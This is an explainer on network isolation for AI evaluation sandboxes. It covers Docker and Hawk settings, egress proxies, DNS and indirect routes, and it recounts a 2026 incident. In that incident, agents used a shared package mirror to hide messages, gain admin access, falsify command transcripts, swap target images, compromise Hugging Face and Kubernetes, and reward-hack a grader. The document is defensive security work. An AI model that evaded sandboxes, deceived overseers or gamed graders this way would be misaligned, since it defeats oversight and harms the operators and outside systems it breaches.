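| Nothing specified | Internet, and other services left at the default | No, unless a sibling grants it | All, if the file defines no networks |
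| `network_mode: none` | Loopback only | No | None |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Internet, and any container on the shared default bridge | Yes | All, if the file defines no networks |
| A network with `internal: true` | Services on that network, and the host's bridge address | No | Only services on that network |
| One ordinary bridge network that every service joins | Internet and every service | Yes | All |

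If a file specifies no network settings, the agent has internet access under Docker but not under Hawk. Hawk's default is safer, but on either platform the agent can still reach a grader in a sibling container if the file defines no networks. METR therefore tells evaluators to set `network_mode: none` on any container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests. This applies even at Hawk's strict isolation level, which lets the sandbox reach only the outside destinations the evaluator has named but does not by itself separate the grader from the agent.

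Hawk sets internet access for the whole sandbox. If one service uses `bridge`, every service gets internet access except those with `network_mode: none`. For example, a file might give the agent internet access to install packages but keep a database with sensitive contents on an internal network. Docker can apply both settings, but Hawk cannot, so it rejects the file. This is much better than running the evaluation with the database connected to the internet.

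Hawk uses a different rule to decide whether sibling services can reach one another. Once a file defines networks, two services can connect only if they share one, and a service that joins none is cut off from all the others even if it has internet access. An evaluator therefore can't infer sibling access from internet access, or the reverse. Hawk also rejects a file that defines no networks, sets `bridge` on one service and specifies no network setting for another. Docker would put those two services on separate networks, and Hawk can't express that separation unless the file declares it.

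`network_mode: none` is the setting with the most consistent meaning. Under Hawk, it blocks access to the internet, the cluster's DNS and all sibling containers, although METR's trusted evaluation program can still run commands and transfer files in the container through an out-of-band channel. Below the strict level, Hawk reopens one inbound port on the main container, but only in evaluations where a person does the task to provide a human baseline, so that the person can log in.

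Even within Hawk, the file alone doesn't determine what a task can do. In some strict configurations, the sandbox is a virtual machine without a network card. Its services can reach one another by name over TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, but they can't ping one another. METR runs tasks that need other network operations, such as port scans, under a different configuration. Otherwise, a hacking agent might fail at a step that would have worked on the task author's laptop.

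Hawk can also run an evaluation locally, where Docker's own rules apply. METR warns that Hawk's protections for the surrounding cloud infrastructure and for other samples (individual runs of a task) do not apply to local runs. An internal network that excludes the host on the cluster may include it when run locally. For other sandbox providers, METR tells evaluators to verify the isolation before relying on it.

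On the cluster, the separation between samples depends on rules attached to the sandbox that sends the traffic. A Kubernetes "namespace" is an administrative grouping of pods and is unrelated to a Linux network namespace. All of Hawk's sandboxes share one Kubernetes namespace, which METR cautions "is not itself a boundary". If a grader runs elsewhere in the same cluster, evaluators should assume that only the agent sandbox's own egress rules stop the agent from reaching it.

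## What egress rules enforce and what they miss

An egress rule specifies which outgoing connections a sandbox may make. Evaluators usually start from a purpose, such as letting the agent install packages. The software that enforces the rule checks addresses, ports, names and sometimes the text of a request, but not whether a connection serves that purpose.

### What a rule can match

The simplest rules match an IP address and a port. On Linux, the kernel's packet filter enforces them using the information in each packet's headers. It can admit traffic to port 443 at a certain address, but it can't check whether the machine there is a package index. Administrators often manage the filter with iptables, which also accepts a host name in place of an address. But iptables looks the name up only once, before it passes the rule to the kernel, and its manual page, *iptables(8)*, calls using names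 that need a DNS lookup "a really bad idea". If the package index later moves, the rule still admits traffic to the old address but not the new one.

Enforcing rules about domain names requires software that follows how a connection starts, usually a proxy, which makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. The client tells the proxy which host it wants, and normally names the host again in the unencrypted opening of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The proxy can check these names against an allowlist, then pass the encrypted data along unread. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that filters this way. The paper acknowledges that this filtering is shallower than rules about individual requests, but the proxy never has to handle the contents of the traffic.

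A web request also has a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send data, and a path, which is the part of the web address after the host name. To match either one in encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The proxy presents its own certificate to the client, which must be set up to trust it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server.

| What the rule matches | Example | What the enforcing software must read | What the rule can't tell apart |
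|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Port 443 at 203.0.113.5 | Packet headers | Different websites at the same address |
| Domain name | packages.example.org | The name in the proxy request or TLS opening | Downloads and uploads |
| Request method | GET only | The decrypted request | A package and a published solution |
| Path | Only addresses under /team-a/ | The decrypted request | Harmless and harmful effects of the same request on the server |

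### Default-deny and "no internet"

A policy must also specify what happens to traffic that no rule covers. In iptables, the kernel checks each packet against an ordered list of rules called a chain. If no rule determines what happens to the packet, the chain's default policy accepts or drops it.

With default-allow, the evaluator has to identify every dangerous destination, and any they forget stays open without a visible sign. With default-deny, a forgotten destination is closed, so the likely result is a failed task. This is the better mistake, but it can still spoil a measurement. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that under Hawk's strict level, a host missing from the allowlist shows up only as failed connections inside the runs. Someone who reads only the scores might blame the model for those failures.

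"No internet" is a weaker condition than default-deny. A rule that blocks public addresses leaves the internal network open unless another rule covers it, and internal services can reveal more than public ones. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK institute AISI, describes an experiment in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all external access and left only the internal proxies that connected the agent to language models. A single API call still returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and the agent used these to reconstruct an accurate chronology of the institute's research themes.

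In Hawk, a sandbox can have full internet access and still be unable to reach other pods, the cluster's machines or the Kubernetes API.

### Traffic through the host and traffic to the host

According to *iptables(8)*, the INPUT chain handles packets for programs on the host itself, and the FORWARD chain handles packets that the host passes on to somewhere else. Commands to the host's Docker daemon therefore go through INPUT. Apart from loopback traffic, each packet goes through only one of the filter's main chains.

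Docker reserves a chain called DOCKER-USER for the operator's own rules. Docker says that packets enter this chain from FORWARD, so its rules never apply to packets addressed to the host. An evaluator would naturally put a sandbox's restrictions in this chain, but even a rule there that drops everything from the agent sandbox would leave the daemon open. Docker's own default has the same limit. When Docker sets the firewall to drop traffic unless a rule accepts it, the setting applies only to forwarded packets.

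A host's firewall rules can miss traffic to ports that Docker has published. When a packet arrives for one of these ports, the host replaces the destination with the container's address before it filters the packet, so the packet counts as forwarded traffic even though it was addressed to the host. Docker warns that ufw, a common firewall program on Ubuntu, doesn't filter this traffic because ufw's rules are in the INPUT and OUTPUT chains, which forwarded packets don't pass through. A rule in the DOCKER-USER chain does apply, but it has to match the container's internal address and port unless it uses an extension that recovers the original ones.

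The table shows which rules apply under Docker's usual iptables setup. It assumes that the agent sandbox is on an ordinary bridge network.

| What the agent tries to contact | Chain that filters the packet | Would a DOCKER-USER rule apply? | Would an INPUT rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public website | FORWARD | Yes | No |
| The Docker daemon, at any of the host's addresses | INPUT | No | Yes |
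| A grader on another bridge, through a port published on the host | FORWARD, with the grader's address substituted | Yes, if it matches the grader's address | No |

An evaluator who uses a firewall to protect the daemon needs a rule in the INPUT chain, unless the daemon listens only on its local socket. OpenAI has not published the firewall configuration from the o1 episode, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule in the wrong chain contributed to it.

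Other software on the host can change which traffic the egress rules block. If the host runs firewalld, a firewall manager, Docker puts all its bridges in a separate zone that accepts traffic by default, so restrictions an administrator has set for the zone facing the office network won't cover containers. Docker also has an experimental option to use nftables, a newer system for managing the kernel's filter. Docker says that operators who switch may have to migrate their DOCKER-USER rules and may also need to change the host's forwarding settings. With nftables, Docker doesn't set up the default drop for forwarded packets either. A path that was blocked before the switch might therefore be open afterward.

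### Destinations to close besides the internet

The host is the first internal destination to close, and a complete policy has to cover several others.

| Destination | What the agent could gain there | How Hawk closes it on Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Host or cluster machine | Control interfaces and other services on the machine | Blocks the networks that hold the cluster's machines |
| Private address ranges, which organisations use for internal networks | Graders, databases and colleagues' machines | Blocks the deployment's main subnet and pod networks; its proxy refuses private addresses |
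| Cloud metadata service, which gives a virtual machine information about itself and often temporary credentials | Access to the evaluator's cloud account | Blocks the service for machines and the equivalent for pods |
| The cluster's control interface | Power to inspect or create containers | Keeps it closed even if the sandbox has internet access |
| Other runs | Answers, or messages left by other agents | Admits only containers from the same run |
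| IPv6 addresses of all of these | The same access by a second path | Its proxy looks up IPv4 addresses only |

Evaluators can easily overlook IPv6 because iptables covers only IPv4, and a separate tool, ip6tables, manages the IPv6 rules. If an evaluator blocks the host's IPv4 address but leaves IPv6 enabled on the network, the daemon may still be reachable at the host's IPv6 address. Hawk's proxy avoids this problem, with the minor drawback that sandboxes can't use it to reach IPv6-only sites.

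Whether a service counts as internal or external can even depend on a setting outside the egress rules. Cloud customers can give services such as a log store or a secrets manager private addresses inside their own network. METR notes that if a deployment does this, Hawk's block on the main subnet also cuts the sandbox off from these services. Without private addresses, the block doesn't cover them, and a sandbox with full internet access could presumably contact them. It would still need valid credentials to get anything out.

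METR also guards against the rules not being applied at all. Hawk's cluster-wide policy covers every pod in the namespaces Hawk labels for sandboxes, whatever the pod's own labels. If a pod there matches no allow rule, it loses all outbound access, including DNS, so a mislabelled sandbox stops working.

DNS needs separate rules because looking up a name sends information outside before any connection starts. Filtering lookups alone is not enough, since a program that already has an address doesn't need to look up a name. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had bypassed DNS filtering, according to the Press Trust of India. In some of Hawk's hardened sandboxes, lookups of outside hosts return placeholder addresses. A program in the sandbox never receives the real address, and its connection goes to a proxy outside the sandbox that checks whether the host is allowed.

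### SplitBench's relay, proxy and firewall

SplitBench, the evaluation framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, gives no environment a direct route out. The agent's container is on a private network whose only exits are a relay to the model service and, if the task's policy permits at least one domain, an egress proxy.

SplitBench's proxy rejects a name that resolves to an internal address, even if the name is on the allowlist. Whoever controls a domain can point its name to a private address, and a proxy that checked only the name would then connect to an internal machine on the agent's behalf. That connection might succeed where the agent's own would fail, because the proxy is outside the agent's sandbox and can have routes that the sandbox lacks.

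The proxy also rejects a connection if the hostname in the client's first TLS message differs from the one the client asked the proxy for. Many websites share servers, so a client could otherwise ask the proxy for a permitted site and then ask the server for another.

The relay and the proxy both process input from the agent, so a bug in either could let the agent take it over. Houlamy and colleagues prepare for this with firewall rules that stop both programs from contacting the machine that runs SplitBench or any private address range. The operator has to install these rules on that machine. If they forgot, ordinary runs would probably look the same, and the missing rules would matter only after an agent had compromised the relay or the proxy.

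The evidence for these network controls is thinner than the evidence for the rest of SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues had an AI attacker try to get passing scores on converted tasks without solving them, and they found no success that came from a flaw in the framework. But they had told the attacker to leave the relay, the proxy and the underlying machine alone, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it from working. They separately reviewed the relay and proxy code and the container configuration. That is a reasonable substitute, but a review can miss mistakes that a determined attacker would find.

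### Hawk's request rules

Under Hawk's strict level, METR normally sends a sandbox's traffic to named hosts through a proxy outside the sandbox. Unlike SplitBench's proxy, it decrypts web traffic and can apply rules to individual requests.

By default, the proxy allows only GET and two other kinds of request to a permitted host, none of which normally change anything on a server, and the request body can be at most one byte. For GitHub and two other code-hosting sites, the proxy also allows the requests that Git, the standard version-control program, needs to download a repository, but agents can't upload code. Evaluators can also write rules for particular methods and paths. One of METR's examples permits downloads of a single organisation's repositories from GitHub.

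These rules work only if the proxy and the server interpret a request the same way. The same path can be written in several forms, and some servers let an extra header override the request's method or path. Hawk's proxy converts each path to a standard form before comparing it with the rules, and it removes any headers that could override the method or path.

Hawk also keeps credentials out of the sandbox. The trusted evaluation program makes all model calls from outside, through a gateway and with a short-lived token, so the agent never has a model key. If a task needs a private repository or a restricted dataset, the proxy can add the required key to requests that a rule permits. The agent can't read this key unless the server repeats the request's headers in its reply, so METR tells evaluators to specify which paths may receive the key.

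Decryption causes some legitimate software to fail. A browser that keeps its own list of trusted certificates can't open encrypted sites through the proxy, and neither can a program that accepts only a server's original certificate. The proxy also doesn't support WebSockets, which many interactive sites use. An agent may lose time to these limits, or fail a task it could have completed on an open network.

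The protection also depends on what access the evaluator grants. If an evaluation permits the whole internet, most of Hawk's configurations allow direct access without a proxy, so requests are neither restricted by method nor logged. Operators can also turn the proxy off, which allows every kind of request to each named host. Readers therefore can't tell which controls applied from the word "strict" in an evaluation's settings alone.

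### Why the proxy must be the only route

Most programs find a proxy through settings such as environment variables, which are named values a program reads when it starts. Programs don't have to follow these settings, so an agent can bypass the proxy if the network has another route.

After the agent in AISI's OpenClaw experiment identified the institute, the researchers added a proxy layer to conceal their internal addresses. The agent could see only dummy keys and dummy model endpoints. It bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to services outside the sandbox and read their TLS certificates, which contained AISI's domain name.

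The experiment shows that a current agent can find a direct route around a proxy when one exists. It isn't evidence that agents bypass proxies during ordinary tasks, because the researchers had asked this agent to investigate its surroundings. AISI describes the proxy as a way of hiding information and mentions no firewall rule that would have forced traffic through it. An evaluator who relied on such a proxy to keep an agent away from a grader would leave the same kind of route open.

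There are several ways to close the direct route. *Steerability via constraints* uses rules in the host's kernel that let the agent's traffic go to the proxy and reject everything else. SplitBench uses a private network on which the relay and proxy are the only exits. Some of Hawk's virtual machines have no network card, and a small relay carries every connection to a proxy outside. METR says that on these machines, even programs that ignore the usual proxy settings go through the proxy. On Hawk's other proxied sandboxes, such programs can't contact any named host. Both results are safe, but a task author who doesn't know which one applies could spend a long time looking for a fault in the task.

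The agent must also be unable to change the rules. Docker's rules are protected because they are in the host's network namespace. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains groups of agents with reinforcement learning and gives them a shared command line with root access inside their sandbox. Its egress rules are in a proxy and a Kubernetes network policy, and nothing inside the sandbox can change either one.

### A permitted destination allows more than the task needs

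A well-enforced allowlist still lets the agent use a permitted service in ways the task never called for. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge this limit in SplitBench. They treat an exposed host service or a missing network rule as a flaw in their framework, but they put misuse of an allowed service outside its scope. Their proxy permits destinations rather than the particular operations a task needs there. A task might require the agent to download a library from a code-hosting site that also hosts a published solution to the task. When they had AI agents convert existing benchmark tasks to SplitBench, they told the agents to add a note wherever an allowed domain made the answer reachable, which warns readers of the results but doesn't block access to the answer.

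Agents can also send data to a permitted service or attack the service itself. OpenAI's agents did both in 2026 with a package mirror they were allowed to use.

Houlamy and colleagues suggest controlling individual requests, as ceLLMate does for agents that use a web browser. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes ceLLMate's two parts, a map of a website that links each request to the action it performs and a browser extension that blocks outgoing requests unless a policy permits them. An evaluator could then let an agent read a page without letting it post a comment. Someone has to prepare and maintain the map, which is practical for a few known sites but much less so for an open-ended list of them. For other traffic, the proxy would have to decrypt everything it inspects, and a compromised proxy could then expose far more than a list of hosts.

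Hawk's method and path rules give only partial protection. METR cautions that they do not limit what an agent can send in a path, query or header, or what a server does when it receives a GET request. A rule can block uploads to a package index and still let an agent pass information to any permitted site whose operator reads the access logs.

Provider-hosted tools bypass the sandbox's network. Some companies that serve language models also offer tools for web search, code execution and connecting to other services, and run them on their own machines. If a model uses such a search tool, the provider's servers fetch the pages and return the results with the model's reply. An agent can therefore read the public web from a sandbox with no internet access, and the egress proxy won't log the page fetches. METR tells evaluators to treat enabling one of these tools as granting network access.

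The place to control provider-hosted tools is the path to the model. SplitBench's relay blocks them by default and also prevents one run from leaving files for another in a shared account. Hawk's gateway can reject requests that use web search or give the provider's code-execution tool a network connection. It can also reject a request that refers to an image or file by its web address, because the provider would otherwise fetch it. The error message names the rejected item but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under evaluation may read the message.

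The operator has to turn on Hawk's restriction, and it applies only to evaluations that run at the strict level with restricted credentials. It covers a whole evaluation or none of it, because all the tasks share one access token. If an evaluator marks a single task as strict inside a less strict evaluation, this closes that task's sandbox, but the model can still use any web search that the provider offers.

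## When a permitted service becomes a route

An agent that can't connect to a forbidden destination, such as a grader, may still reach it through a service the agent is permitted to use. Such a path is an indirect route. Suppose the egress rules let a sandbox contact only a package mirror, and the mirror can contact the internet to fetch packages. If the agent can choose which addresses the mirror requests, it in effect has internet access, even though every connection complies with the rules.

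A shared service can also connect two agents whose sandboxes can't send each other packets, if one agent can store information there and the other can read it.

### Unintended use, excessive permissions and unknown vulnerabilities

A service that works as designed can still open a route if the agent uses it in a way the evaluator didn't anticipate. For example, an agent can store a message in a package repository. Other services have more permissions than the task needs. A mirror might be able to reach any internet address when it needs only a few package registries, or a login meant for downloads might also allow uploads. A service can also have a vulnerability, unknown to its operator and maker, that lets the agent make the service do things its settings forbid.

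Strictly speaking, only unintended use and excessive permissions are misconfigurations, because the evaluator could have chosen another service or other settings with the knowledge available at the time. The evaluator can't prevent an undiscovered flaw through configuration, but still decides what a service can reach, and therefore how much an agent gains by taking it over. A publicly known vulnerability that the operator hasn't patched is closer to a misconfiguration, since a fix usually exists.

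Evaluators can find excessive permissions by reading the configuration, and then remove them. Unintended use is harder to spot because no single setting looks wrong. Evaluators can't fix unknown vulnerabilities in advance, but they can limit the damage, for instance by putting a second barrier behind the service.

### OpenAI's shared package mirror

All three kinds of opening appeared in OpenAI's training runs and evaluations between May and July 2026. OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access. To let agents install software anyway, OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, as a package mirror. Many runs shared credentials for the mirror, which could contact the internet to fetch packages. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026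 technical report on what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note on the mirror asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. | Unintended use of the shared credentials |
| 26 May | Agents made the mirror send requests to outside addresses, which gave them internet access. | A vulnerability, combined with the mirror's own internet access |
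| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the mirror. | An unknown vulnerability, which they exploited with the shared credentials |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic made the mirror unavailable. OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the mirror, which also erased the notes. | |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt mirror and started a new message board on it. | A different unknown vulnerability for internet access; unintended use for the board |
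| 13 July | Agents regained administrator access. | Another unknown vulnerability |

Agents left the notes in May using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, which also let them store files that other runs could read. When OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, it removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the functions that had led to administrator access and restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make. Two days later the agents were communicating again, by creating folders on the mirror and writing messages in the folder names. Removing the credentials had not prevented this because agents could create the folders without logging in, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

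Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents could create the folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. They also understand that Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see which packages other runs had fetched, so some noticed that other agents were at work before anyone had left a message. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents' credentials were too powerful would have missed this.

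Misconfiguration's role in the break-ins is less clear. OpenAI describes the main flaws as previously unknown and reported them to JFrog. But Thrive, an IT services company, writes that, according to JFrog's release notes, the chained attack depends on anonymous access, which is off by default. Thrive only supposes that OpenAI had turned it on. OpenAI's chronology gives this some support, since it lists anonymous requests that succeeded after the rebuild.

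The mirror's internet access was a separate problem. The first outside page agents reached through the rebuilt mirror was an open-source project's public bug tracker. A package mirror has no obvious reason to contact a bug tracker, so OpenAI had apparently not limited the mirror to package registries. That limit would not have fixed the vulnerability, but would have made it much less useful.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror.

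An indirect route can also reach a service that listens only on loopback. According to an entry for 12 June, agents had the mirror send a request to its own loopback address and return the reply. Loopback gives no protection here because the request comes from the machine itself. An evaluator who moves a control interface to loopback therefore also has to check whether any other service on that machine makes requests on an agent's behalf.

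OpenAI had several chances to close the route sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises that an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port scan, and responders traced it to agents that were using the mirror as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The responders advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the break-in in July did not grasp the significance of the communication between agents. This probably explains why the rebuild removed one path to administrator access but did not prevent a new message board.

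Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, by combining leaked login credentials with vulnerabilities in its software. About 700 agents took part, according to Wijk and colleagues.

### What the agents wanted from the grader

Most of the agents on the message board were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. The target runs in a separate container and holds a flag. Under the instructions, agents had to use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach.

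OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out from public material how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags, but many believed, based on the benchmark's published paper, that the grader would also read the transcript of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

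Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the check. OpenAI confirms that its grader differed from the public version and did not test which method an agent had used. The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and OpenAI writes that this did not improve their scores.

The indirect route threatened the validity of the scores even though the agents had no need to contact the grader. A calculated flag would have passed all along, and some agents learned about the benchmark's code after they had reached the internet through the mirror. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, and OpenAI does not say how many scores depended on calculated flags.

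The belief in a stricter grader also explains much of what the agents did next. Wijk and colleagues examined the 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour for new participants. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader's source code, information about the grader or direct access to it. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' runs.

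These percentages are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. The categories also overlap, because an agent could want another run's records to learn how the grader had treated it.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Both motives were clearly present, but many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The explanation from Wijk and colleagues seems more convincing for these agents, because finding out how to pass without an answer made more sense than stealing one.

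The grader ran only after an agent had submitted its work and could no longer act, so agents could not observe it themselves. Some left programs in their containers to detect the grader reading the flag file and report to the message board. Many of these attempts failed or raised false alarms, but one program sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. This came too late to help the agent that had left the program, but later agents used the information to target their own programs more precisely. The container could evidently still send messages during grading, so cutting its connection to the mirror before grading would have closed this path.

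Other agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. They took over part of the software that executed their commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, though all of these cases were small tests. They could not rule out subtler falsification.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contain altered command output, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. Evaluators who rely on transcripts to catch invalid successes need to know which records an agent can alter.

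### Replacing the target through the mirror's cache

The agents on the message board also used the mirror to try to swap their targets for easier ones, without contacting the orchestrator.

An orchestrator may fetch a container's image by name from a local store, and OpenAI's mirror held copies of such images. From 9 July, agents exploited an unknown vulnerability in how the mirror stored these copies and got it to save an image of their own under the name of a trusted benchmark image. OpenAI writes that if the orchestrator had then created or restarted a target using that image name, it could have fetched and run the substitute. The agent would then have controlled its own target.

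Agents also built substitute versions of many targets, in which the specified vulnerability actually led to the flag. An agent attacking a substitute would have appeared to solve the task as intended, and might have passed even the transcript check that the agents imagined. But a substitute could take effect only after the running target reloaded, and the agents had no reliable way to trigger a reload.

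The agents looked for a route by experimenting on themselves. Long-running agents persuaded others with little budget left to crash their own targets, even though doing so would almost certainly make those agents fail their tasks. Another group tried to trigger resets of whole containers. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never reported back, and the others then warned one another not to repeat it.

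OpenAI confirmed that the mirror had stored the substitute image, but found no evidence that any other run fetched or executed it. Wijk and colleagues never saw a replacement succeed either. They think the plan may have had no chance of working, because the evaluation might never have fetched targets from that part of the mirror. OpenAI, which knows its own infrastructure better, treats the danger as real. The data Wijk and colleagues had for this question ended on 13 July and lacked small parts of many transcripts, so their failure to find a success is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own search.

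An evaluator could have prevented this attack without knowing about the vulnerability, either by keeping target images in a store that agents can't influence or by having the orchestrator compare each image with a cryptographic fingerprint recorded in advance. The fingerprint check would expose a substituted image whatever its name. For both defenses, it matters where the orchestrator gets its files, and a list of the systems that the agent can contact doesn't show that.

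### From the mirror to a Kubernetes control interface

On 19 July, agents reached an orchestrator. They exploited a Linux kernel vulnerability to escape one of the mirror's containers and gain full control of its host machine. From there they moved through connected systems and obtained the highest level of access to a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They used that access to start a container with extensive privileges and the host's storage attached. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store OpenAI kept in the cloud.

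In the o1 episode, the orchestrator's control interface was open on the agent's network. OpenAI reports no comparable opening here. The agents reached Kubernetes by taking over a service that ran on the cluster, so an attempt to connect directly from an ordinary sandbox might well have failed, making the control interface look safe. The kernel flaw was recent but already public, so this step was partly a failure to patch in time.

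OpenAI also reports that, in an ExploitGym environment that day, an agent gained full control of its challenge container and replaced the programs that accepted connections there with its own. Other agents were connecting to the same place, according to OpenAI's chronology. About half an hour later, an agent captured a flag with a working exploit, and OpenAI lists this as a solution to the intended challenge. If this happened in the same container, the result is hard to interpret, because an agent that controls its target can also make it easier to attack.

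Outsiders have checked this part of the story less thoroughly. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but has not published a separate account from CrowdStrike. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the breach of Hugging Face.

### Indirect routes that earned a reward in training

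After the incident, OpenAI searched earlier training runs for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. A testing interface let it submit inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version produced the same outputs. The agent found a vulnerability in this interface that let it write files into the environment where the hidden library was stored. It then copied the library into its submission and received a high reward.

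This was an indirect route to the answer. The agent needed the testing interface for honest work, and the interface had to connect in some way to the reference library. According to OpenAI, the agent wondered whether there was a "grading integrity issue" and then went ahead.

Another agent had to set the last-updated time of a post on a local social media site to a particular value, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with full administrative rights. It used these rights to take control of the environment and change the time. Here the cause was excessive permissions, which an evaluator could have found by checking which account the browser used.

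An indirect route does more harm in training than in an evaluation. A false success makes an evaluation's result wrong, but rewarding one in training also makes the model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI later used AI monitors, which it had tuned to recognise this kind of behaviour, and found that agents had probed its infrastructure more and more often during one of the runs that produced the main model behind the July incident. It thinks the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened, though a rising rate in one run can't show how much difference the rewards made.

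### Blocked tasks and persistence

The agents often began looking for other routes after the intended one failed. On 8 May, a few days before the first note, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. The agent that left the first note also needed a file it could not get. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, but it explains that faults are hard to avoid in training runs of this size. The o1 agent, too, scanned its network because its target was down.

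OpenAI published several figures on what preceded the search for other routes in July.

| Finding | Who measured it, and how | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks | OpenAI, from many earlier attempts | An unsolved task may still have a solution |
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from these 198 | OpenAI, from the messages | Agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they found the board |
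| Agents joined the board more often at higher levels of reasoning effort | OpenAI, by comparing effort settings | More effort also gives an agent more time to come across the board |
| The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt | OpenAI, with a test that it built after the incident | OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no sample size |

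The first two figures imply that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. Part of the difference is probably due to time, since an agent that solves its task stops working. But Wijk and colleagues saw the same pattern in the transcripts they read, where agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite the benchmark developers' estimate that the specified vulnerability can't lead to the flag in about 30–40% of the target programs. If the same share of tasks is impossible, that would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. The estimate may be too high, but models may also have passed some impossible tasks by other means, because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag.

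The result on reasoning effort is somewhat better evidence that persistence matters, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the effort levels. Some levels were far above what its customers can use. But OpenAI does not say whether it spread the levels evenly across easy and hard tasks, and it presents the result in a chart without stating the rates in the text.

The hundredfold drop is the largest effect that OpenAI reports, and it came from changing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to its tools), not from changing the network. OpenAI says in one place that it used ChatGPT's harness and prompt, and in another that it used those of Codex, its coding agent. Because it changed the prompt and harness together, the result can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI also says that the tendency "can drop" by this much, which may describe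 the best case.

Evaluators should probably still tell agents to stay within bounds and to report a task that appears broken. But the ExploitGym instructions limited agents to one vulnerability, and many ignored this. Even a low rate of violations can still cause an incident when there are tens of thousands of agents. A single agent started the main message board, and over a thousand others then benefited from what was on it.

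### OpenAI's network remedies

OpenAI made the most drastic changes first. On 19 July it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day it temporarily cut off all outgoing network access for research runs and required them to use small virtual machines. It also blocked access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from this environment.

OpenAI's longer-term plan prohibits direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Two independent layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. These measures address some of the three kinds of opening better than others.

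| Remedy | Unintended use | Excessive permissions | Unknown vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mirror | Solved for this service | Solved for this service | Solved for this service |
| Isolate, restrict or replace other services | Solved only if no run can see traces of another | Largely solved | Fewer functions for an agent to exploit |
| Two independent isolation layers | No help with a service that both layers permit | One layer can block what the other wrongly allows | Less to gain from a compromised service |
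| Virtual machines for agents' code | No help | Little help | Protection against kernel flaws, but not against flaws in the virtual-machine software |

Removing the mirror is the only remedy that deals with every kind of opening, but only for that one service. Agents still need software packages for many tasks. If OpenAI supplies them through another shared service, that service could become a message board too. Installing the packages before the run would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to know in advance which ones the agent will need.

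The two isolation layers are most valuable against unknown vulnerabilities. If an agent takes over a service and gets past the sandbox's controls, it still can't reach the internet or an orchestrator as long as the cluster's controls also restrict that service. This works only if the layers are independent. Two firewalls that both made an exception for the same package mirror would have stopped very little in July.

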